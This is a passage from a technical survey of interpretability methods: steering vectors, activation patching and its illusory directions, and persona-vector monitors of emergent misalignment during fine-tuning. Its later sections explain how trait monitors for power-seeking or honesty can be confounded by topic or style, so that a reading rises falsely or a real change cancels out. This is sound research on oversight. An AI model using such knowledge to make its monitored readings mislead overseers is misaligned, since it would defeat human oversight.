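| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The paper concludes that the vectors are observationally equivalent. The last column casts doubt on this, because a random vector with no component along v apparently does as well as v.

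Neither the null-space argument nor a linear steering effect explains this result. If v⊥ were in the null space, v + v⊥ would work as well as v, but v⊥ alone would do nothing. If the steering effect were linear, random perpendicular vectors should have no effect on average, because v⊥ and −v⊥ are equally likely and, to first order, have opposite effects on the score.

A more likely explanation is that the score barely responds to any of these vectors. Suppose the unsteered replies score 0.88, v raises the score to 0.90, and v⊥ leaves it at 0.88. The ratio of the two steered scores is 98%, even though v⊥ had no effect. The ratio measures the vectors' relative effect only after one subtracts the unsteered score from both steered scores.

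The paper reports that, for Qwen, the formality scores with v and v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.022, or 2.5%, at every strength. This implies scores of about 0.88 or more, on a scale that ends at 1. The paper plots the unsteered score but does not state it in the text. If the unsteered replies already score that high, v has little room to raise the score. Steering with −v, towards informality, would show whether the score can move at all.

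The correlations don't support equivalence well either. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected a small d and a high correlation between the scores under the two vectors, but the correlations range from 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation between replies would lower them even if the vectors were identical, so we'd need the correlation between two runs with the same v to judge whether these values are too low for equivalence.

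It is also unclear how large the random component was. The method requires v + v⊥ to be about as long as v, but adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If the sum is only 2% longer than v, the random component is just a fifth as long as v. The two steering vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so near-identical scores would be unsurprising.

Even a large random component would be little evidence about null spaces, because its effect on any one trait would be small even if J had no null space. By the paper's illustrative numbers, about a quarter of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space, and the rest can affect the logits. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is 1/64, or about 0.016. If formality rises linearly along some direction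 w and v has a cosine of 0.3 with w, a random vector as long as v changes formality about 5% as much as v does.

The logits would be a better test than the score. Suppose that the model responds linearly and equally strongly in every direction, and that perpendicular vectors change the logits in perpendicular ways. If v⊥ is as long as v, the ratio of the change from v to the change from v + v⊥ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the model responds to v⊥ just as strongly as to v. If v⊥ were a null vector, the ratio would be 1. A ratio of around 0.7 is therefore not a sign of partial equivalence, because geometry alone would produce it.

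The experiment may still show that steering tolerates random noise, if v steers these models at all. It doesn't show that the noise has no effect on the output.

### Equal scores and unequal side effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath describe their scores as a conservative test of equivalence. If two vectors give different scores, their full outputs must differ too, but two vectors with the same score can still produce very different text.

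Suppose a formality score is the average of the true formality f and a spurious correlate, the length l. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the same effect on the score, even though the first makes the text more formal and the second only makes it longer. The paper's own scores also use sentence length.

Two vectors can get the same score on a measure of behaviour but have different side effects, unless their effects on the output are exactly the same. The narrower the measure, the more vectors count as equivalent, and the more of them may steer something other than the intended concept. For example, measuring formality and length separately would distinguish a vector that changes formality from one that changes length.

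### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behaviour

An experiment in 2024 gave more direct evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. It began with a vector that made the chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then searched for a new vector, perpendicular to the first, that produced the same average activations at layer 16. Each later search required the new vector to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

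Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. But the new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and shortening some of them to 7 removed the effect.

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect without representing different things. Suppose the amount of code depends on the sum of three coordinates. The vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) are perpendicular, and each sums to 3. All three share the component (1, 1, 1), which also sums to 3 but has a length of only 1.73. The difference between (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is (2, −1, −1), which sums to zero and so lies in the null space.

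One proposed explanation is that the code vectors share a small component in this way. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors share the direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or 0.035. At a length of 20, this gives a component of at most 0.71. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of only about 0.10 to have the same component. This would explain why the later vectors had to be longer.

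But a shared component doesn't explain what happened when the researcher averaged 20 code vectors. Averaging preserves the component along the shared direction, so the average should have worked as well as each vector. Instead, it produced code only after the researcher rescaled it to restore its length.

Another possibility is that different changes at layer 8 produce the same activations in later layers, which is what the search selected for. Suppose a later unit switches on when either of two coordinates exceeds 4. The perpendicular vectors (6, 0) and (0, 6) both switch it on. Their average, (3, 3), does not, but stretching the average back to a length of 6 gives about (4.2, 4.2), which does. Shortening (6, 0) to a third of its length gives (2, 0), which does not switch it on. This toy unit reproduces the pattern in the experiment through a nonlinearity that a single matrix J would not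 capture.

The results don't show which explanation is right. The vectors may also be unnatural inputs that the model never encounters in normal use, as their length suggests. In that case, many directions can cause the behaviour, but we can't conclude that the model has hundreds of internal representations of "write code".

### A patch that activates an unused path

To find out what a model itself uses, researchers often prefer activation patching to steering. They run the model on one input, save an activation, and insert it while the model runs on another input. If this changes the output to what the first input would produce, the activation seems to carry the relevant information.

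They can also patch a single direction v, scaled to length 1. If the activation is h on the original input and h′ on the other one, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The patch gives h the same component along v that h′ has and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Because the inserted value is one the model actually computes, a successful patch seems to be better evidence than successful steering.

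Makelov and colleagues show with a three-unit network that it can still mislead. The network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and gives the output

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching the first unit changes nothing, because its output weight is zero. Patching the second changes nothing, because it has the same value on every input. Now patch the direction that combines them, (1, 1, 0)/√2. With an original input of 1 and another input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is

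2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch works perfectly, even though the third unit, which normally carries x to the output, still has its old value. The patch's success makes the direction look as though it stores x.

The direction succeeds by combining a unit that correlates with the input and a unit that affects the output. Neither unit has both properties. The first unit's correlation with the input determines the size of the patch. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant.

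In steering, the researcher chooses the strength, so adding a null-space component such as the disconnected unit to the vector does not change the output. In patching, the strength depends on the activations' components along v, so a direction that has no effect on the output can control how far the patch pushes another direction that does. Similarly, steering vectors that have the same effect on the output can give different results when used to read activations.

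### Evidence from language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

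They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way, to find one direction in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream. They measured success by how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses it.

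| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its part inside the null space | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the learned direction has a substantial effect, but removing the part of the direction that has no causal influence eliminates most of that effect. Patching the whole MLP activation doesn't help. These results match the three-unit example. The part with no causal influence and the rest of the direction are also similar in length, as the theory predicts for the most effective illusory direction.

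By contrast, removing the null-space part of the residual-stream direction barely changes its effect, and patching the whole activation has a similar effect. No direction is in the null space of every later component, so the researchers defined the null space here by the query matrices of the three attention heads most responsible for choosing the name. The null-space part can therefore still act through other components, which explains its 13.9% effect.

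The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the MLP result isn't simple overfitting. When random matrices replaced the MLP's weights, training still found an effective direction, and its effect was even stronger. A successful patch therefore can't show that the model learned to store the position signal in this MLP.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts. They made a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by patching one direction in an MLP, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part. They also showed that a popular method of editing facts, which makes a small change to an MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to this kind of patching in several layers of GPT2-XL. This may explain an earlier finding that the method works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

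They expect illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the MLP's hidden values will usually correlate with the signal and its output weights can usually produce that signal. They support this with theoretical arguments and some measurements, but demonstrate the full effect only for the name task and factual recall.

### Is it really an illusion?

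Whether the misleading direction is an illusion depends on what counts as the true explanation. In the three-unit network, even this is a matter of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. Describe the same hidden activation with these three perpendicular axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the value x/√2 and an output weight of √2.
- (1, −1, 2)/√6 varies with x but has an output weight of zero.
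- (−1, 1, 1)/√3 has a nonzero output weight but is always zero.

The first axis, which we called illusory, now carries x to the output, since x/√2 × √2 = x. The second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. The network's inputs and outputs give no reason to prefer the original axes to these.

Whether a direction appears illusory also depends on which units are grouped into a component. Suppose the first two units form one component and the third belongs to another. Patching the whole first component gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so the component does not normally carry x. Removing the disconnected unit from the direction also eliminates the direction's effect. Both results suggest an illusion. But if all three units form one component, patching the whole component changes the output to 5, just as patching the direction does. Removing everything in the null space of the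 output weights leaves the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching that also changes the output to 5, so neither check now suggests an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues reply that real models have meaningful boundaries, because attention heads and MLP layers seem to perform different functions. A rotation that mixes them would probably give a more complicated explanation.

A second objection is that the MLP might contain two active signals that cancel. In the component made up of the first two units, patching (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 4, while patching (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 4, so patching the whole component has no effect. Both directions could therefore carry x, with the patch merely separating them. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers. Their result with random weights also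 shows that such pairs can arise without a learned function.

Wu and colleagues disputed the "illusion" interpretation in a 2024 reply. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". On this view, a dormant path is a real part of the network because activating it changes the output.

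The two sides are partly answering different questions. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the behaviour, which may be enough for someone who wants to change the model. Explaining the model's normal behaviour also requires evidence that the model uses the path on ordinary inputs. The random-weight result is a strong reason not to infer this from the patch alone.

### Comparing a part with the whole

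Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place. Whole-state patching requires no training, so it shows how much the network's own computation at that place changes the output.

One might expect a part of the activation to have less effect than the whole. To see why this is wrong, let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the sensitivity of the output. To first order, patching everything changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes it by

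(w·v)(v·Δ).

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ, because a dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Some of the effects can be negative, and a single direction's effect exceeds w·Δ exactly when the other effects add up to a negative number.

The largest possible effect of one direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

which occurs halfway between the directions of w and Δ. In the three-unit network, raising the input by 1 gives Δ = (1, 0, 1), and w = (0, 2, 1). Patching everything raises the output by 1. Patching the best single direction raises it by ½(1 + √10), or about 2.08. The training objective determines whether a method finds this direction. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, rewards a more confident output, so it favours directions with large effects.

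Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the median result was within 3% of that effect. Both versions started from the same directions, so the objective must account for most of the difference.

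They also mapped six smaller models layer by layer, and DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of input could affect. For one film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the direction DAS learned produced 86%.

At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, which is the pattern of the patching illusion. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their original values, about three quarters of the total effect at these places disappeared, so most of it ran through changes in attention, though not necessarily attention to the patched position.

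In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% for the whole activation. The direction may still represent the position signal, but its larger effect isn't evidence that it isolates the signal better.

### Which checks help

Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in places that all the information must pass through, especially the residual stream. For a direction in an MLP, they remove the part in the null space of the output weights and patch again. They also check how much each part varies between inputs. If the part that can affect the output barely varies, it is probably dormant. For a direction in the residual stream, they examine which earlier components contribute to it and which later ones respond to it.

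Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the learned patch's effect to the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. They measure the whole-state effect both with that place patched alone and with one other part of the sentence patched too, in case the information is useful only in combination, and use the larger effect. If the ratio is significantly above 1, they attribute the excess to the training objective. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, they don't treat a successful learned patch as evidence that the network uses that place. They then hold attention fixed to see how much of the effect depends on it. The procedure takes at most five patched runs of the model per test pair.

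The ratio measures the size of an effect but doesn't identify the right direction. The misleading direction in the three-unit network has a ratio of exactly 1, so it passes if we treat all three units as a single component. Whole-state patching can also miss information that the network combines from three or more parts of a sentence.

These experiments replace values from one run with values from another, so their results don't apply directly to steering, which adds a fixed vector. The theory suggests that a difference of means is less likely than a trained direction to produce exaggerated effects, because it isn't calculated to produce a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, outside the name task, patching along the difference of means gave about 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole state.

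A direction can match the whole activation's effect and still include spurious correlates. If the two inputs differ in both formality and length, copying the whole activation transfers both. A direction that mixes them could have the same effect as the whole activation, a ratio of 1, and still change the length of the text.

Separating the two requires pairs that differ in only one respect. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied six grammatical tasks in which the original pairs changed both the number of the subject and the noun itself, as in "senators" and "minister", so they built new pairs that changed only the number. On the new pairs, the median effect of DAS ranged across models from 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of replacing the input, close to the range of 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. The larger effect of DAS in these tasks therefore did not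 come from the change of noun, though even the new pairs can't separate grammatical number from other features of the plural form.

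## What a mixed vector does in steering and monitoring

In the two-feature model, when the correlate matches the concept in 90% of examples, the difference of means points along a + 0.8b, where a is the concept's direction and b is the correlate's. Researchers can add this vector to activations to steer the model, or project activations onto it to monitor the concept. The b component affects steering only if later layers respond to it, but any change in the correlate changes the monitoring score.

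### Adding the vector

Suppose again that formality is the concept and length is the correlate. Adding 2(a + 0.8b) moves the average informal activation, (−1, −0.8), to the average formal one, (1, 0.8). But one in ten informal texts is long, and adding the vector moves these texts from (−1, 1) to (1, 2.6), even though no text in the data has a length coordinate above 1, apart from noise.

If the later layers ignore b, the reply becomes more formal but not longer. If they lengthen the reply in proportion to the length coordinate, every reply grows by the same amount. If they respond only to changes between −1 and 1, a short text goes from −1 to 0.6 and its reply gets much longer. A long text is already at the upper limit, so its reply stays the same length, and a test on long texts would miss the side effect.

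Mixing in the correlate can even make the vector look better. Suppose the later layers set the formality of the reply to the formality coordinate plus half the length coordinate. Adding the vector a raises formality by 1, and adding a + 0.8b raises it by 1.4. The mixed vector has 1.28 times the norm of a, but it still raises formality by 1.09 when rescaled to norm 1, so a researcher who measured only formality would choose it.

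### Reading with the vector

A monitor projects each activation h onto the vector and tracks the average. Since a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, the score is

h·(a + 0.8b) = s + 0.8c + noise.

Suppose the share of long texts rises from 50% to 75% while the share of formal texts stays at 50%. The average of c rises from 0 to 0.5, which raises the average score by 0.4. If the share of formal texts had risen from 50% to 70% instead, the average score would have risen by the same amount.

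The monitor can also miss a real change. If the share of formal texts falls from 50% to 30% while the share of long texts rises to 75%, the two effects cancel and the average score stays the same.

With a noise variance of 0.25 and 400 texts, the average score has a standard error of at most about 0.08, so a significance test would correctly detect a rise of 0.4, which is about five standard errors. The test couldn't show which feature caused the rise, even with more data. The linear discriminant, a + 0.33b, is a better monitor here because its average rises by only 0.17.

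### Equal effects, different readings

Two vectors can have the same effect when we add them to activations and still give different readings when we use them for monitoring. Suppose activations have three coordinates: formality f, length l and topic t, where t is +1 for texts about law and −1 for texts about cooking. The later layers compute 3f + l and ignore t. Adding either p = (1, 0, 0) or q = (1, 0, 2) raises the result by 3, but an activation's dot product with p is f, while its dot product with q is f + 2t, which also depends on the topic.

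| Text | Activation | Output | Output after adding p or q | Reading with p | Reading with q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, short, law | (1, −1, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Formal, short, cooking | (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Informal, long, law | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Informal, long, cooking | (−1, 1, −1) | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

No steering experiment can distinguish p from q, because both raise the output by 3 on every text. But as a monitor, q ranks the informal legal text above the formal recipe. If the share of legal texts rises from 25% to 75%, the average reading with p doesn't change, but the average reading with q rises by 2, as much as if the texts had gone from entirely informal to entirely formal.

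The component along t lies in the null space of the later layers, but it still changes the reading because the projection is computed from the whole activation. This also happens if t has a small effect on the output. If the output were 3f + l + 0.01t, adding q instead of p would raise it by 3.02 instead of 3. Few behavioural tests would detect that difference, but the readings would differ as much as they do when t has no effect.

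Conversely, if t were zero in every text but the later layers responded to it, p and q would give identical readings but have different effects.

Even without a null space, the best vector for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering it. Suppose the directions a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.3 instead of being perpendicular. Adding a changes only the concept, but reading with a gives s + 0.3c, which includes some of the correlate. Reading with a vector perpendicular to b, such as a − 0.3b, removes the correlate, but adding that vector to steer also lowers the correlate by 0.3.

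Bajwa and Poesio compared how well directions steer and detect behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They scaled each direction so that adding it once moved the average activation without a behaviour to the average activation with it. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour better and the difference of means steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection. Good detection is therefore weak evidence of good steering, and vice versa.

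### Answer formats in steering experiments

A steering vector's effect can depend on features of the prompt that are unrelated to the concept. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for this dependence in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's persona or its attitudes to AI risk. They computed each vector by taking the mean activation at answers that showed the target behaviour and subtracting the mean activation at answers that did not.

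A vector's steerability on a question is the slope of a line fitted to the logit differences measured when the vector is added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Each difference is the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The slope is positive if the vector shifts the model towards the behaviour and negative if it shifts the model away from it. For several datasets, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions.

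Much of this variation followed the answer format. In some datasets the vectors worked better when the behaviour was option A, and in others when it was option B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", the word also mattered, and steering tended to work better towards "Yes". Yet Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the training data, so neither was correlated with the behaviour.

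A steering vector can fail on half the questions and still work on average. Suppose each unit of steering raises the logit difference by 1 in favour of the behaviour and by 2 in favour of the letter A. The slope is then 3 on the half of the questions where A is the answer showing the behaviour, and −1 on the half where B is. The average slope is 1, so the vector would look effective in an evaluation that reports only the average.

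Tan and colleagues suggest that in such cases the vector encodes spurious factors instead of the behaviour. The experiment supports a somewhat weaker conclusion, that the side effect occurs even with balanced data. Balancing should cancel a simple preference for A from the difference of means, as it cancels b in the two-feature model when ρ = 0. The letter may have survived because its effect on the activation isn't a fixed vector. Or the steering vector may be free of spurious factors, and the later layers may respond to it differently in the two formats. In some datasets the format also explained only a little of the variation, so other factors must matter too.

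The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models' steerabilities. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the dataset and the behaviour. When Tan and colleagues added prompt instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, the vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also treats steerability as largely a property of the dataset.

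Braun et al. found the same problem in 2025 with seven types of prompt. Every type moved the behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied greatly between examples and often went the opposite way. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated.

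Neither predictor shows that a vector represents only the concept. Average cosine similarity can be higher for a confounded dataset than for a balanced one. In the two-feature model without noise, if the correlate always matches the concept, every pair has the same difference, 2(a + b), and the average similarity is 1. If the correlate is independent of the concept, the differences are 2(a + b), 2a or 2(a − b), and the average falls to about 0.73.

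### Changing an answer without changing the reasoning

Even if a vector fixes a model's wrong answers, it may not represent the right concept. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, tested this on simple logic problems. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to decide whether a second statement follows from a first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" almost every time and missed all 4,957 contradictions.

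They built a steering vector from contradictions the model had answered correctly, after seeing worked examples, and contradictions it had got wrong. The correct answers were all "contradiction" and the wrong ones were all "entailment", so the difference of means could not separate better reasoning from a preference for one word.

When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector at layer 13 of 16 on contradiction problems only, accuracy rose to 100%. They then added it on 500 entailment problems, 99.6% of which the model had solved without it. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model answered "contradiction" 298 times. If the vector had improved the model's reasoning, it should not have changed these answers.

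In two further tests the vector again behaved like a preference for a word. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the logit of the favoured answer gave the same accuracy as steering. In the second test, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the two parts could be steered separately. Steering only at the answer fixed every contradiction, and steering only during the reasoning fixed none. The failure during the reasoning is limited evidence, because the vector came from activations that ended in the answer word and might not carry over to earlier positions, even if some other vector could improve the reasoning there.

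The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. It states that no strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But in its table for the unrestricted vector, accuracy rises from 69.6% without steering to 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. The 69.6% covers both kinds of problem, so the weaker strengths seem to fix the contradictions without damaging the entailments.

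Even if the table is right, the vector could encode only a preference for a word. Suppose the unsteered model favours "entailment" by 5 logits on entailments and by 1 on contradictions. A constant push of 3 towards "contradiction" leaves margins of 2 and −2, so every answer is right. A push of 6 leaves −1 and −5, so every answer is "contradiction". In this example, the unsteered model already distinguishes the two kinds of problem, and the push of 3 only corrects its threshold.

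Yuan and Vlachos also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. They caution that it may detect the model's already chosen answer instead of its reasoning. For this model, it seems more likely that the probe detected the type of problem, perhaps from a repeated name. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was right almost exactly when the problem was an entailment problem, and the probe could predict correctness without using information about the answer or the reasoning. The probe's error rate of under 1% in the early layers fits this explanation, because the wording of the problem is already available there.

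### Persona vectors as monitors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen and colleagues introduced the method for finding these vectors in 2025. It takes a description of the trait in ordinary language and automatically extracts a difference of means, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers can use the result for steering or monitoring.

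According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), Chen and colleagues validated the vectors by monitoring and steering a running model, predicting how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) would change its traits, and flagging training data likely to cause unwanted changes. *Concept Influence* (2026) also reports that they identified fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular persona. These tests are useful for checking whether a vector's readings vary with behaviour, but a mixed vector can pass them if the correlate and the trait change together in the datasets tested.

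In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They chose seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. Each trait's direction is the difference between the means of the two resulting sets of 150 activations, scaled to length 1.

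They computed these directions once, before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, they regularly ran the model on the same 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction. Fixed prompts help because changes in what users ask about cannot affect the readings. But fine-tuning may still change how the model represents style or topic, and that would shift the readings along a mixed direction. They chose the layer by how strongly the directions steered the model, which does not test how well the directions work for monitoring.

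The seven directions also overlap. The directions for desirable traits have positive cosine similarities with one another and similarities of −0.20 to −0.45 with those for undesirable traits. If a model moves one unit along the power-seeking direction and the similarity with harmlessness is −0.3, the harmlessness reading falls by 0.3. So a change in one trait's reading is hard to attribute to that trait alone.

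Nghiem and colleagues avoided some of these problems by calibrating the readings against behaviour. They fine-tuned four models on four datasets, measured how often the replies were misaligned, and fitted a regression that predicts this rate from all seven readings. They then tested this monitor on three new datasets, counting a checkpoint (a saved stage of training) as dangerous if more than 6% of its replies were misaligned. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed about four of these (1.8%) and raised false alarms on about five of the others (2.0%). The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent, but the result is still good evidence that the combined readings predict misalignment under similar conditions.

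It isn't evidence that each reading measures its named trait. Most of the movement during fine-tuning was along a single axis, and two Llama models that moved the same distance along it had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the readings in almost the same direction, and only the distance moved distinguished the two.

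Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the same directions to compare harmful training with a matched control. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all. Fine-tuning on only correct answers moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as changing all the answers to harmful ones did. Yet the model trained on correct answers became no less aligned on questions about its self-interest, the behaviour closest to power-seeking. If both movements were in the same direction, about two thirds of the fully harmful model's change in reading came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful content.

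Kaplan calls the readings "sensitive but not specific". But the control, a model trained on correct answers, was not entirely harmless. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model. Part of the change in the reading may reflect this loss of caution rather than a change of style.

The readings were much more informative when measured from the control. At 75% harmful answers, the power-seeking reading had reached 71% of its full shift, and so had the change in self-interested behaviour with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the model's answers to the same questions hardly changed. So a reading that moves while the answers stay the same isn't necessarily a false alarm, because it may reflect a change that appears in the model's behaviour only in another setting. Single readings are also less precise than they look,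 since readings from two training runs that differed only in random seed could differ by about 20% of the full shift.

Readings can also change within a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks activations along an axis that separates a model's default assistant character from other personas. The activations moved furthest from the assistant end in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. This could be a real change of character, as the researchers interpret it, but an axis with a component along topic would also give different readings for therapy and coding. One could test this by checking whether replies with the same reading depart equally from the assistant's usual behaviour in every topic.

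### Does non-uniqueness undermine drift monitoring?

The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* claims that non-identifiability could make drift monitoring unreliable, and the vectors p and q show how. This would happen only if the monitor used a vector like q and activations varied along q's extra component for reasons unrelated to the trait. Having many equivalent vectors guarantees neither condition, because the researcher may have chosen p, or the topics may stay the same. The extra component can even improve the reading, as in Haufe and colleagues' example, where a sensor with no brain signal helps cancel the heartbeat.

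In a version of their paper that covers five traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar steering scores. If activations varied equally in all directions, readings along these vectors would have a correlation of −0.54, so one monitor would tend to rise when the other fell. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not compare the actual readings. As with the random perpendicular vectors, the similar scores may also mean only that neither vector had much effect.

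The paper tested steering on prompts with new topics and genres, again comparing outputs and not readings. The results don't support the equivalence of v and v + v⊥ very well. On the original kind of prompt, the effects of steering with the two vectors differed by a Cohen's d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above the paper's threshold of 0.2. The paper attributes this to more variable scores, but Cohen's d already divides by the variability.

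Their estimate of the null space is also flawed. They ran 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably, which gave about 60 for Llama. They assume the remaining directions don't affect the output, but acknowledge that they haven't verified this. Activations from 200 prompts can vary around their average along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have shown no variation whatever the model did. A direction along which activations don't vary is also harmless in a monitor, since it adds the same amount to every reading. The method cannot find the dangerous directions, along which activations vary a great deal but this variation hardly affects the output.

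Kaplan's control shows that readings can change a lot without the behaviour they are named after. It doesn't show that non-uniqueness is the cause, because a uniquely determined mixture such as a + 0.8b could produce the same result. A direct test would compare the readings of two vectors that have equal effects on the output, using texts that differ in topic but not in the trait. If only one reading changed, the part of the vector that doesn't affect the output would be responsible. If both changed equally, the correlate would be in the part the two vectors share.

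## Sparse autoencoders when concepts occur together

A researcher chooses a concept before fitting a probe or a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find all of a model's features at once, without labels. The method assumes that each activation combines only a few of a very large number of features. Training the language model leaves open which axes to use, and this assumption can settle the choice. But if two features usually occur together, the same assumption can favour a mixture of them.

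### What the objective rewards

An SAE turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus a constant. Training minimises

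‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty, which pushes most latents to zero. Shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually fixes each direction's length at 1. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

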